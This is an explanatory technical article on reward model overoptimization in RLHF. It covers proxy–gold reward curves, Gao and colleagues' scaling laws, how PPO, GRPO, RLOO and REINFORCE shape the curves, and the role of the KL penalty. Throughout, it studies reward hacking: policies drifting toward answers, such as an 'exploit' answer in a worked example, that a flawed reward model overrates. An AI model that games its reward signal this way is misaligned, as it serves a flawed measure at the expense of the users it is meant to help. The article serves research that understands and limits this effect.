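# How the RL Algorithm and Its Settings Change Reward Model Overoptimization Curves

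## What do proxy–gold curves measure, and what makes up a training recipe?

Reward model overoptimization is a decline in the quality of a language model's answers that begins when developers train the model too hard against a reward model, an imperfect automatic judge of those answers. The reward model's scores keep rising during the decline, so a developer who watches only those scores won't notice it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers fit simple curves to the rise and fall of quality, with one fitted number for the early gain and another for the later loss. Both numbers may depend on the reward model, since a better one should be harder to exploit. But each curve comes from particular training runs, so the numbers may also depend on the many training settings that have nothing to do with the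 reward model.

The judge is a *reward model*, a language model that outputs a single score instead of text. Developers train it on comparisons in which people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training adjusts the reward model until the picked answers tend to score higher. In the standard formulation, the probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and a score of zero has no meaning until someone chooses a reference point.

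The language model being trained, called the *policy*, then writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities toward the answers with high scores. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the reward model's score as a proxy that at best correlates with how well the finished model serves its users. The score that training optimizes is therefore called the *proxy reward*. Measuring true quality would require human graders at many points in many training runs, so researchers often substitute a second, more trusted evaluator. Its score is the *gold reward*, which training never optimizes directly. A *proxy–gold curve* plots both rewards against a measure of how far training has moved the policy.

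The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained policy π from its starting policy π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = average of [log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)] over answers y that π writes to prompts x

Researchers estimate the KL distance by sampling answers from the trained policy, adding up the log-probabilities of their tokens (the word fragments a language model writes one at a time) under both that policy and the one it started from, and taking the difference. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At a KL distance of 10 nats, an answer sampled from the trained policy is typically e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable under that policy as under the starting one. KL distance is not strictly a distance, because swapping π and π₀ changes its value, but the name is still commonly used.

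### The synthetic design

Researchers had often seen overoptimization before *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it carefully. Human labels were too expensive for this, because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements. The three OpenAI researchers replaced the humans with a large reward model and treated its scores as the ground truth. This gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow written instructions.

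Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. (They had also tried drawing the labels at random in proportion to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier.) They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They dropped two smaller proxies that did barely better than chance. For the main experiments, they used PPO to optimize a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, already trained on human demonstrations, against each proxy. They set the KL penalty coefficient λ, the weight on KL distance in the training objective, to zero except in one set of runs that varied it. Afterwards they shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance.

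Gao and colleagues show what the proxies reward with the question of what is full of holes but still holds water. They used *best-of-n*, which involves no training and simply keeps the answer with the highest proxy reward out of n draws. With a 12-million-parameter proxy and n = 10, the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, and the gold reward was back up at 0.55. Gold reward rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many prompts.

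The design is biased because a proxy that learns from a gold model of the same family may share its errors, and the plot doesn't show errors that both models make. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023, ICML version) add that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that it probably underestimates more as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The heights of these curves are therefore less trustworthy than their shapes.

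### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plot rewards against d, the square root of KL distance. For small changes to a policy, KL distance grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary length. In their runs without a KL penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, which makes d roughly proportional to steps. For the gold reward R they found

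R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

with separate values of α and β for each method. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which climbs roughly in proportion to d but not exactly so. The two coefficients describe the gold half of the plot only.

In the reinforcement learning form, α is the gold reward at d = 1, since log 1 = 0. The average gain per unit of d is R/d = α − β log d, so each time d grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) the average gain drops by β. To find the peak, differentiate:

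dR/dd = α − β log d − β

This is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the gold reward peaks at

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

The height of the peak is R(d*) = d*(α − β(α/β − 1)) = βd*. The curve returns to zero, the level of the starting policy, at d = exp(α/β), which is e times d* and about 7.4 times the peak's KL distance.

The exponential makes the peak very sensitive to the ratio of the coefficients. With α = 3 and β = 1, round numbers chosen only for illustration, the peak lies at d ≈ 7.4, a KL distance of 55 nats. Raising β by 10% moves the peak to d ≈ 5.6, or 32 nats, and lowers its height from 7.4 to 6.2. A training setting that shifted β by this much would move the best stopping point to a much smaller KL distance, even though the two curves would look similar near the start.

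For best-of-n the same steps put the peak at d* = α/2β, with height α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score. That is the location of the peak and not its height.)

The reinforcement learning form cannot be right near the origin. As d shrinks toward zero, −β log d grows without limit, so the formula implies that gold reward initially rises at an infinite rate as the policy moves. α should therefore not be read as the slope at the start of a run. Gao and colleagues note the problem and tried two fixes. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) gives a finite slope but extrapolated substantially worse. A power law, d(α − βd^γ), also gives a finite slope, but it adds a third fitted parameter, γ, and the best fits made γ so small that the curve was nearly the same as the logarithmic one. They had no theoretical derivation for the logarithm, but kept it because it fitted and extrapolated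 better than the alternatives.

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. The coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of comparison data, and below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly improved on chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that α is connected with simple noise in the proxy, because some of the pressure toward high proxy reward selects for noise and is wasted. Such noise can slow the gain in gold reward but cannot reverse it, so something else must make gold reward fall. They attribute β mostly to the policy's answers leaving the range on which the reward model was trained, and they interpret the lower β of larger proxies as a sign of greater robustness.

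In this interpretation, the coefficients are properties of the reward model. The experiments behind it varied the reward model and held the training method fixed, so they could not have detected whether the coefficients also depend on the training method.

### The algorithms

A *recipe* is the training algorithm together with all its settings. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) distinguishes the source of the reward, which defines what training optimizes, from the optimizer, which determines how to estimate advantages and how far the policy may move in one update. The *advantage* of an answer is how much better it scored than expected. All four algorithms below raise the probability of answers with positive advantage and lower the probability of those with negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage, but they differ in how they estimate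 the expected score.

REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest, subtracts a baseline b from the reward r:

A = r − b

The baseline can be the average reward in the current batch or a running average over recent batches. Any baseline that does not depend on the answer reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction. However, a batch average is a crude estimate of the reward to expect on a given prompt, because it mixes easy prompts with hard ones.

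REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) draws K answers to each prompt and compares each answer with the average of the others:

A_i = r_i − (sum of the other K − 1 rewards)/(K − 1)

The expected reward is now specific to each prompt. Each answer's baseline excludes that answer's own reward, so the gradient estimate remains unbiased. Every token in the answer receives the same advantage.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski, Dhariwal and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, commonly gets its expectation from a second network. This value function V predicts, from the prompt and the text so far (s_t), how much reward is still to come. The advantage of the token at position t is

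A_t = G_t − V(s_t)

where G_t is the reward that actually followed. Many implementations smooth this with generalized advantage estimation (GAE). They compute the error in each one-step prediction, δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), and add up the errors with shrinking weights: A_t = δ_t + gδ_{t+1} + g²δ_{t+2} + …, with g between 0 and 1. At g = 1 the sum collapses to the simple formula. PPO also limits how far each update can go, by the clipping described below. The price is a value network that, for language models, is often as large as the policy.

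Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value network and, like RLOO, compares answers to the same prompt. It draws a group of G answers and standardizes their rewards:

A_i = (r_i − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that if all answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update, even if all the answers are bad.

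Suppose four answers to one prompt score 1, 2, 3 and 6. RLOO assigns them advantages of about −2.7, −1.3, 0 and 4. GRPO assigns about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6, which is the same pattern on another scale. Lambert shows that if GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the two sets of advantages would differ only by the constant factor G/(G − 1), where G is the number of answers per prompt. The division matters when some prompts have a wider spread of scores than others. If the four scores were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the RLOO advantages would shrink tenfold but the GRPO advantages would stay the same, so GRPO gives near-ties the same weight as clear differences. For the original scores, REINFORCE with a batch average of 5 would give −4, −3, −2 and 1, making three of the four answers less likely mainly because the prompt was hard.

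### The settings

The KL penalty coefficient λ controls how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting policy. The algorithm usually maximizes r − λ·KL, where r is the reward. Most PPO and RLOO implementations subtract the penalty from the reward before computing advantages, while standard GRPO adds it as a separate term in the loss. The effect of λ depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward model score shifts the balance between reward and penalty as much as halving λ does, so two papers that use the same λ may be applying penalties of different strength relative to the reward.

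The learning rate sets how far the policy's weights move in one update. Gao and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which rescales gradients by their recent size, so multiplying the whole objective by a constant barely changes the step, and the step size depends mostly on the learning rate. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to answer questions by browsing the web and found that the learning rate was the most important setting to tune.

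Papers do not always separate two meanings of batch size: the number of answers the policy writes before any update begins (the rollout) and the number that go into a single update (the minibatch). A larger minibatch averages out more noise from individual answers. Minibatch size also interacts with the learning rate. When memory limits forced Nakano and colleagues to use 16 times as many minibatches as PPO's default, they compensated by cutting the learning rate by a factor of 4. Rollout size also matters because by the last minibatch the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. Compared with smaller rollouts in fewer minibatches, Nakano and colleagues' large rollouts made KL distance grow more slowly early in training, and the results depended less on λ until the run neared convergence.

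Samples per prompt, written K in RLOO and G in GRPO, is the number of answers sampled for each prompt. More samples give a steadier estimate of the expected reward on that prompt, but if the total number of answers per batch is fixed, each batch contains fewer prompts. PPO and REINFORCE can work with a single answer per prompt.

Sample reuse is the number of passes, or epochs, that training makes over one rollout. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a loop that collects data with the current policy, shuffles it, divides it into minibatches, updates on each in turn, and repeats for a set number of epochs before collecting again. Reuse reduces the number of new answers that training must generate, but the policy then learns from increasingly stale ones.

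Clipping limits the damage from staleness. PPO computes the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout, and maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where the clip function holds ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, once a good token has become more than 20 percent more probable, the objective goes flat and pushes it no further. The same happens once a bad token has become more than 20 percent less probable. If the token has moved in the wrong direction, the correction stays at full strength. This comparison is with a policy from moments ago, whereas the λ penalty compares with the policy from before training began. On the first update of a rollout ρ equals 1 and clipping does nothing. Lambert notes that many language model runs make just one update per batch, in which case it never acts at all.

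The number of training steps completes the recipe. Its plainest effect is on where along the curve a run ends.

Gao and colleagues list six reinforcement learning settings in an appendix of the published version but do not explain the labels. The right-hand column follows the explanations in *WebGPT*, which shares an author and nearly all the values with their paper, so this reading is likely but unconfirmed.

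| Setting | Value | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adam learning rate multiplier | 0.004 | Learning rate as a fraction of the one used in pre-training |
| Batch size | 256 | Streams of answers generated in parallel |
| Timesteps per rollout | 256 | Answers per stream before updates begin |
| Minibatches per epoch | 128 | Updates per pass over the rollout |
| PPO clipping parameter | 0.2 | ε in the clipped objective |
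| GAE bootstrapping parameter | 0.95 | g in the advantage estimate |

On this reading, each rollout held 256 × 256 = 65,536 answers, and each update used 512 of them. Large rollouts like this slowed the growth of KL distance in *WebGPT*. The learning rate would be between 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, judging by the pre-training rates that *WebGPT* gives for GPT-3 models with 13 billion and 760 million parameters. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters, much closer to the smaller model, which suggests a rate near the upper end. *WebGPT* also split long answers into chunks of at most 64 tokens and treated each chunk as a separate action. If Gao and colleagues did the same, a rollout held fewer than 65,536 whole answers.

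The list omits the number of epochs, training steps and samples per prompt. Nakano and colleagues used one epoch because they cared more about saving computation than samples. Clipping still affected 1 to 2 percent of tokens in their runs because the policy drifted over the 128 updates within each rollout.

Gao and colleagues say they mostly kept PPO's default values and warn that "it is possible that there exist different trends for other hyperparameter configurations". They report no experiments that varied any of these settings except λ.

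## Why would the curve depend on how the policy was trained?

In one idealized case the curve would not depend on the training method at all. Suppose a run maximizes average proxy reward minus λ times KL distance, and the optimizer finds the exact maximum. For each prompt x, the resulting policy is

π_λ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

where r is the proxy reward. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/λ) over answers from the starting policy, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training on this objective therefore just reweights the starting policy, multiplying each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its proxy reward. To check that this is the maximum, solve the formula for r and substitute it into the objective, which becomes λ log Z(x) − λ·KL(π‖π_λ). Only the second term involves π, and it vanishes when π = π_λ.

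*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) stresses that this form follows from the objective, not from PPO, GRPO or any other algorithm. λ is the only free parameter, and lowering it moves the policy along a single path. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) assumes that training converges to this solution and writes KL distance and gold reward as explicit functions of λ, which gives the whole gold curve.

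A made-up prompt with three possible answers shows how the curve appears. An ordinary answer starts with probability 0.59 and scores 0 on both the proxy and gold rewards. A good answer starts with probability 0.40 and scores 1 on both. An exploit starts with probability 0.01 and scores 2 on the proxy reward but −1 on the gold reward.

| λ | KL distance (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
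| No training | 0 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 0.33 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 2.28 | 1.56 | −0.15 |

Gold reward rises, peaks and falls even though the calculation includes no training algorithm, so reward model error is enough to cause overoptimization. Zhu and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the true rewards of three answers are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first answer with the second, but only one of the first with the third. The third answer wins that one comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, a reward model fitted fully to the data scores the third answer infinitely far above the first, and the policy converges to an answer whose true reward is 0.

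With λ at zero, as in Gao and colleagues' main runs, the exact solution puts all probability on the top-scoring answer. Their curves come from checkpoints before that point, so the argument must also cover the policies along the way. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyzes a policy that chooses among fixed problem-solving strategies and learns by natural policy gradient, which measures the size of an update by the change in the policy's probabilities rather than its weights. After training time τ, each strategy's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(τ × its success rate). This is the same reweighting, with τ in place of 1/λ, so an ideal run without a penalty would pass through the same policies as an ideal sweep over λ. The learning rate and the number of steps could change only how fast the run moves and where it stops. Any other dependence on the training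 recipe has to come from runs that depart from this ideal path.

### How much an exact run can gain

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out what the exact solution is worth. Their first theorem is

gain in the trained reward = λ · [KL(π_λ‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π_λ)]

The bracketed term is the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. To prove the result, we take logarithms in the formula for π_λ, which gives r = λ[log(π_λ/π₀) + log Z]. The average of r over answers from the trained policy is λ·KL(π_λ‖π₀) + λ log Z, and its average over answers from the starting policy is −λ·KL(π₀‖π_λ) + λ log Z. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the rise in proxy reward. In the three-answer example at λ = 1, the two divergences are 0.145 and 0.140, and proxy reward rises by their sum, 0.285. The exact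 solution traces the highest achievable curve of proxy reward against KL distance, because a policy with higher proxy reward at the same KL distance would exceed the maximum of the objective.

The theorem refers to a policy that nobody has trained yet. A second theorem removes that obstacle:

gain in r′ = Cov₀(r′, exp(r/λ)/Z)

Here Cov₀ is the covariance over answers from the starting policy, r is the reward used in training, and r′ is any reward used to judge the result. If r is the proxy and r′ is the gold evaluator, the formula predicts the gold curve from samples drawn before training. The gain is positive while the most heavily weighted answers have above-average gold reward, and it turns negative once the largest weights go to answers with poor gold reward.

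Monteiro Paes and colleagues replaced these averages with averages over samples and found that about 1,000 answers per prompt were enough over most of the range. Small values of λ needed more, because a few high-scoring answers then carry nearly all the weight. With n samples, the estimated KL distance cannot exceed log n, which it reaches when all the weight falls on one sample. For the 10,000 samples they used in their main curves, the limit is 9.2 nats, and their curve for a safety task ends at 9.14. Placing a peak at 20 nats would require at least e²⁰, or about 485 million, samples per prompt.

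Their first theorem, which they present as a correction to the older rule that reward grows with the square root of KL distance, agrees with that rule more than "correction" suggests. If rewards on a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, reweighting raises the mean by s²/λ at a KL distance of s²/2λ², so the gain is exactly √2·s·d, which is linear in d, the square root of KL distance. For other distributions, this holds approximately while the change is small. The corresponding slope for gold reward is √2 times the standard deviation of gold reward times the correlation between proxy and gold. So in an exact run, the early slope depends on the two reward models and the starting policy, not on any training setting.

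Proposition 3 of Monteiro Paes and colleagues compares two exact runs with the same λ, one trained on gold reward and the other on the proxy. The difference in gold reward between them depends on exp(error/λ), where the error is proxy minus gold. Before normalization, an answer that the proxy overrates by 1 gets about 7 times too much weight at λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 times too much at λ = 0.1. They use this to explain why weak penalties lead to overoptimization.

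Policies trained with the same KL penalty λ can end up at different KL distances. Suppose a proxy doubles every gold score. Its errors are large, but they have the same effect as halving λ, so the policy moves further along the same curve, to a higher gold reward. Only errors that distort the relative spacing of answers' scores change the curve. Such errors arise easily when, for example, annotators compare step-by-step answers only with each other and direct answers only with each other. The data then do not determine the gap between the two groups' scores, so a proxy can favor one group by any amount without increasing its training loss.

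Proposition 4 bounds the loss by the typical size of the error times a constant. For rewards between −1 and 1 at λ = 0.1, that constant can be as large as 5 billion, so although the bound is valid, it is too loose at small λ to predict anything.

### A ceiling on every recipe

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit that does not assume exact optimization. In their model, every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. Someone collects M comparisons before seeing the prompt. The starting policy picks among suitable answers without knowing their rewards. The trained policy may use the comparisons in any way, as long as its KL distance stays within a budget K (in this formula K does not mean samples per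 prompt). Then

gain in gold reward ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

so the gain is at most of order √min(log M, K).

The first half of the proof uses the budget to show that the gain is at most K/t + ts²/2 for any positive t. Minimizing this bound over t gives s√(2K). The second half uses the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which on average at most 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than the best of these, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows only like √(2 log N).

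With M = 100,000, the number of pairs that Gao and colleagues labeled, the data limit takes over at 12.2 nats if every answer suits every prompt (p = 1). The ceiling there is 4.9 standard deviations. With p = 0.01, the limit takes over at 7.6 nats, where the ceiling is 3.9 standard deviations. Doubling the data adds at most 0.7 nats to the useful KL budget. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a budget that grows like log(pM).

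The proof doesn't depend on how the policy learned from the comparisons, so within the model the ceiling applies to every algorithm and setting. The half of the ceiling that comes from the budget, s√(2K), equals √2·s·d, the straight line that an exact run follows when its proxy is perfect. Since α is the gold reward at d = 1, no training method in this model can have an α above 1.41·s.

The ceiling flattens but never falls, so it gives no estimate of β. To show that the ceiling is nearly reachable, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy equal to the average gold reward given the comparison data. With that proxy, every policy's expected proxy and gold rewards are equal, so gold reward cannot fall while proxy reward rises. The decline in gold reward comes from flaws in real proxies and from policies that move toward those flaws. Independence is also a strong assumption, because it means that comparing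 two answers reveals nothing about a paraphrase of either. Real reward models generalize across similar answers, and p is only a rough substitute for that. The paper's experiments support the √log M growth, but they use best-of-n and computed reweightings rather than trained policies.

### How training misses the exact solution

When Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained policies with PPO and GRPO, both stayed well below the best achievable curve. There are several theoretical explanations for this gap.

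Plain gradient updates favor answers that are already common. In a policy that stores one adjustable number, a logit, for each answer, natural policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to r minus the average reward. REINFORCE multiplies that difference by the answer's current probability, because it learns from an answer only as often as the policy samples it. In the three-answer example, natural policy gradient would at first raise the exploit's logit almost three times as fast as the good answer's, while REINFORCE would raise the good answer's about 15 times as fast as the exploit's.

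With exact gradients and a small learning rate, REINFORCE raises the good answer's probability to 90 percent at a KL distance of 0.56 nats, while the exploit's falls to 0.7 percent. This gives a proxy reward of 0.91 and a gold reward of 0.89. The exact solution at almost the same distance, in the λ = 0.5 row of the table, has a higher proxy reward of 0.99 but a much lower gold reward of 0.59. Falling short of the best achievable proxy reward can therefore improve gold reward. Gold reward peaks near 0.99 on the REINFORCE path, compared with 0.62 for the exact solutions, and the exploit takes over only after a long plateau. This advantage is partly luck, because the same lag in raising the rarer answer would have reduced gold reward if the exploit had been common and the good answer rare.

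Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, proved that the lag can be extreme. They constructed a case in which the starting policy needs at most six draws on average to produce the best answer. REINFORCE still reduces that answer's probability to an exponentially small value while average reward climbs, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. This happens even with exact gradients, and at any strength of KL penalty. A penalty weak enough to permit near-optimal reward pulls the policy back only after most of the fall in probability has occurred. Huang and colleagues expect the problem in practice too, but their theorem covers a worst case and gives no estimate of how often it occurs. They propose repeatedly resetting the penalty's reference policy to the latest policy, which means the penalty no longer measures distance from the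 start of training.

GRPO misses the exact solution for a different reason. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) analyzed the algorithm without clipping and derived the policy it converges to. That policy multiplies each starting probability by 1/(1 − x) instead of exp(x), where x is the answer's standardized advantage over the policy's average, divided by the penalty coefficient λ. The two factors are nearly equal when x is small, but the first grows without limit as x approaches 1. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the effective penalty coefficient λ times the standard deviation of rewards, so the penalty weakens as the policy narrows.

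If two equally likely answers differ in reward by only 0.01 and the KL coefficient λ is 0.04, the exact solution raises the probability of the better answer to 56 percent. By Vojnovic and Yun's formula, GRPO with large groups raises it to 99.96 percent. Much of the KL distance can then come from choosing between nearly tied answers, which a proxy is most likely to rank in the wrong order. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation and correcting its KL term together restore the exact solution.

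Code can also implement the KL term incorrectly, depending on how it estimates the term and whether it puts the estimate in the reward or the loss. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, checked two common estimators in both positions. Only one of the four combinations, the plain log-ratio of probabilities subtracted from the reward, gave the correct gradient on average, and only for answers sampled from the current policy. The same log-ratio placed in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so on average it has no effect, whatever the value of λ. The version common in GRPO code gives a biased gradient. Two runs that report the same λ may therefore have different objectives.

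### Wasted KL distance and different behavior

Some of these failures may only waste KL distance. Suppose recipe A follows R(d) = d(α − β log d). Recipe B produces the same changes in answer quality but spends c² times as much KL distance on them, for example because noisy updates also alter wording that affects neither reward. Whatever A achieves at d, B achieves at cd. B's curve is therefore

R′(d) = R(d/c) = (d/c)(α − β log(d/c)) = d[(α + β log c)/c − (β/c) log d]

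This has the same form as A's curve, with new coefficients:

α′ = (α + β log c)/c and β′ = β/c

Since α′/β′ = α/β + log c, the peak moves from d* = exp(α/β − 1) to cd*, and the KL distance at the peak grows by a factor of c². The peak's height stays the same, because β′ · cd* = βd*. The numbers below are illustrative and use c = 1.5.

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | 0.77 |
| β | 0.4 | 0.27 |
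| KL distance at the peak (nats) | 20.1 | 45.2 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.79 | 1.79 |

The coefficient β has fallen by a third, although both recipes use the same reward model and produce the same behavior. Someone who read β the way Gao and colleagues do would conclude that recipe B had a more robust reward model. In the best-of-n formula, α similarly becomes α/c and β becomes β/c², so the peak height α²/4β does not change.

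The derivation assumes that c is constant, which would not hold if random drift causes the wasted KL. Drift adds KL distance roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while steady movement in one direction adds it in proportion to the square of that number. The wasted share would therefore shrink as the run goes on, and the new curve would no longer have exactly the fitted form.

A recipe can also produce different behavior at the same KL distance, as REINFORCE does in the three-answer example. The two curves there peak at 0.99 and 0.62, so stretching the horizontal axis can't turn one into the other.

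Researchers can distinguish these cases by comparing the height of the gold peak across runs with the same starting policy, proxy, gold evaluator and prompts. Equal heights at different KL distances suggest wasted KL distance, while different heights mean that the recipes found different behavior. The fitted coefficients give the height as β·exp(α/β − 1), but the exponential makes this unreliable unless both runs have passed their peaks. For shorter runs, researchers can plot gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL distance. If one recipe only wastes KL distance, the two lines coincide, because the same behavior gets the same pair of scores. In the three-answer example, the lines are far apart at a proxy reward of 0.91, where gold reward is 0.61 for the exact solution and 0.89 for REINFORCE.

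## Does the KL penalty change the curve or only where a run stops on it?

Gao and colleagues tested this in their only runs with a nonzero KL penalty coefficient λ. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a 1.2-billion-parameter proxy with several values of λ and plotted proxy and gold reward against KL distance. The gold curves overlapped, so at the same KL distance, a run with a strong penalty had about the same gold reward as a run with no penalty. The runs differed in how far along the curve they went, because under the larger penalties KL distance eventually leveled off, and gold reward leveled off with it. The researchers compare this to early stopping, since a developer could reach any of these gold rewards by training without a penalty and keeping the right checkpoint.

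In terms of the fitted curve, λ changed neither α nor β. It only set the distance d at which the run ended.

At the same KL distance, the penalized runs had higher proxy reward than the unpenalized run, so the gap between proxy and gold was wider. Because of this wider gap, λ was set to zero in all the other experiments.

### How much the stopping point matters

Even if λ doesn't change the curve, it can greatly change the final policy. If proxy reward rises linearly with d, with slope m, the penalized objective is m·d − λd², because d² is the KL distance. This peaks at d = m/(2λ), a KL distance of m²/(4λ²), so halving λ quadruples the KL distance at which the run settles. The table below uses m = 1 and the gold curve of the illustrative recipe A above, with α = 1 and β = 0.4.

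| λ | KL distance where the run settles (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 0.11 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 0.056 | 80 | 9.0 | 1.10 |

All three runs lie on one gold curve. Doubling the best λ would lose 15 percent of the gold gain, and halving it would lose 39 percent. Whether a larger λ helps depends on whether the run would otherwise end before or after the peak. Final rewards alone can therefore show a strong effect of λ, in either direction, even when λ doesn't change the curve.

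A recent sweep with a very large effect may be a case of this. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies with online direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses no numerical reward. The policy writes two stories for a prompt, a judge model picks the better one, and training minimizes

−log σ(β_DPO · Δ)

Here Δ is the rise in the picked story's log-probability since the start of training, minus the rise for the other story. β_DPO has the same role as λ. If the judge prefers one story to another 73 percent of the time, the loss is smallest at Δ = 1/β_DPO, which is 10 nats at β_DPO = 0.1 and 500 nats at 0.002. A smaller β_DPO therefore lets the policy move much further.

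The default policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit users' votes on stories. It compared stories in pairs, and Raychev and colleagues converted the results to Elo ratings. Across five values of β_DPO, the peak gold rating rose from 357 at 0.1 to 1,122 at 0.002, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. Weaker regularization improved the proxy reward as well as the gold rating.

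The sweep lasted 260 steps, compared with about 460 in the main experiments. At β_DPO = 0.1, the gold rating reached about 378 at the last step, after the last recorded KL value, so that run was probably still improving when it ended. Most of the sweep seems to lie on the rising side of the curve, where increasing KL still raises the gold rating and the later decline, described by β, is barely visible.

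The peak ratings of 357 and 1,122 correspond to recorded KL distances of 0.061 and 0.887. If the starting policy is at zero Elo, the gain per unit of d (the square root of KL distance) is about 1,450 Elo for the strongest regularization and 1,190 for the weakest. A single curve that bends downward would produce a mild decline like this. The arithmetic is only suggestive because the KL values were smoothed before they were stored, and some are negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be. Raychev and colleagues decline to infer a precise reward–KL curve from them.

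*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) also varies the penalty coefficient λ, to compare PPO with a new algorithm on summarization and dialogue. It plots each run's final reward model score against its final KL distance, and the two algorithms' curves look much the same. Each point comes from a run with a different λ, whereas a proxy–gold curve usually follows the checkpoints of a single run. The two kinds of curve coincide only if the penalty acts purely as early stopping. In Gao and colleagues' sweep, the penalty did so for gold reward but not for proxy reward, which is the score in the Q-learning plot. A developer who used such a plot to predict an unpenalized run would probably overestimate its proxy reward at each KL distance.

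Comparing only final rewards can also miss a trade-off with stability. In a 2026 lecture, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert describes a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so he and his coauthors set the penalty to zero.

### Why did only the proxy reward rise?

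In an ideal run, neither curve would depend on λ, because an unpenalized run would pass through the same policies that a sweep over λ would produce. Proxy reward at a given KL distance did depend on λ, so at least some of Gao and colleagues' runs must not have been ideal.

The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL distance but left the gold curve unchanged. The penalized policies therefore behaved differently from the unpenalized ones, and their extra proxy reward brought no extra gold reward. A reduction in wasted KL distance could explain the higher proxy reward, since a penalty discourages changes that use up distance without raising the reward. But if the penalty did nothing else, gold reward would also have risen faster and peaked at a smaller KL distance.

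When Leo Gao announced the paper on a forum, one commenter was surprised that training with and without the KL penalty would produce different policies that happened to get the same gold model score. The commenter also argued that the gold scores could not stay equal if the proxy were very good. If the proxy were identical to the gold model, a penalty that raised the proxy reward at a given KL distance would also have to raise the gold reward.

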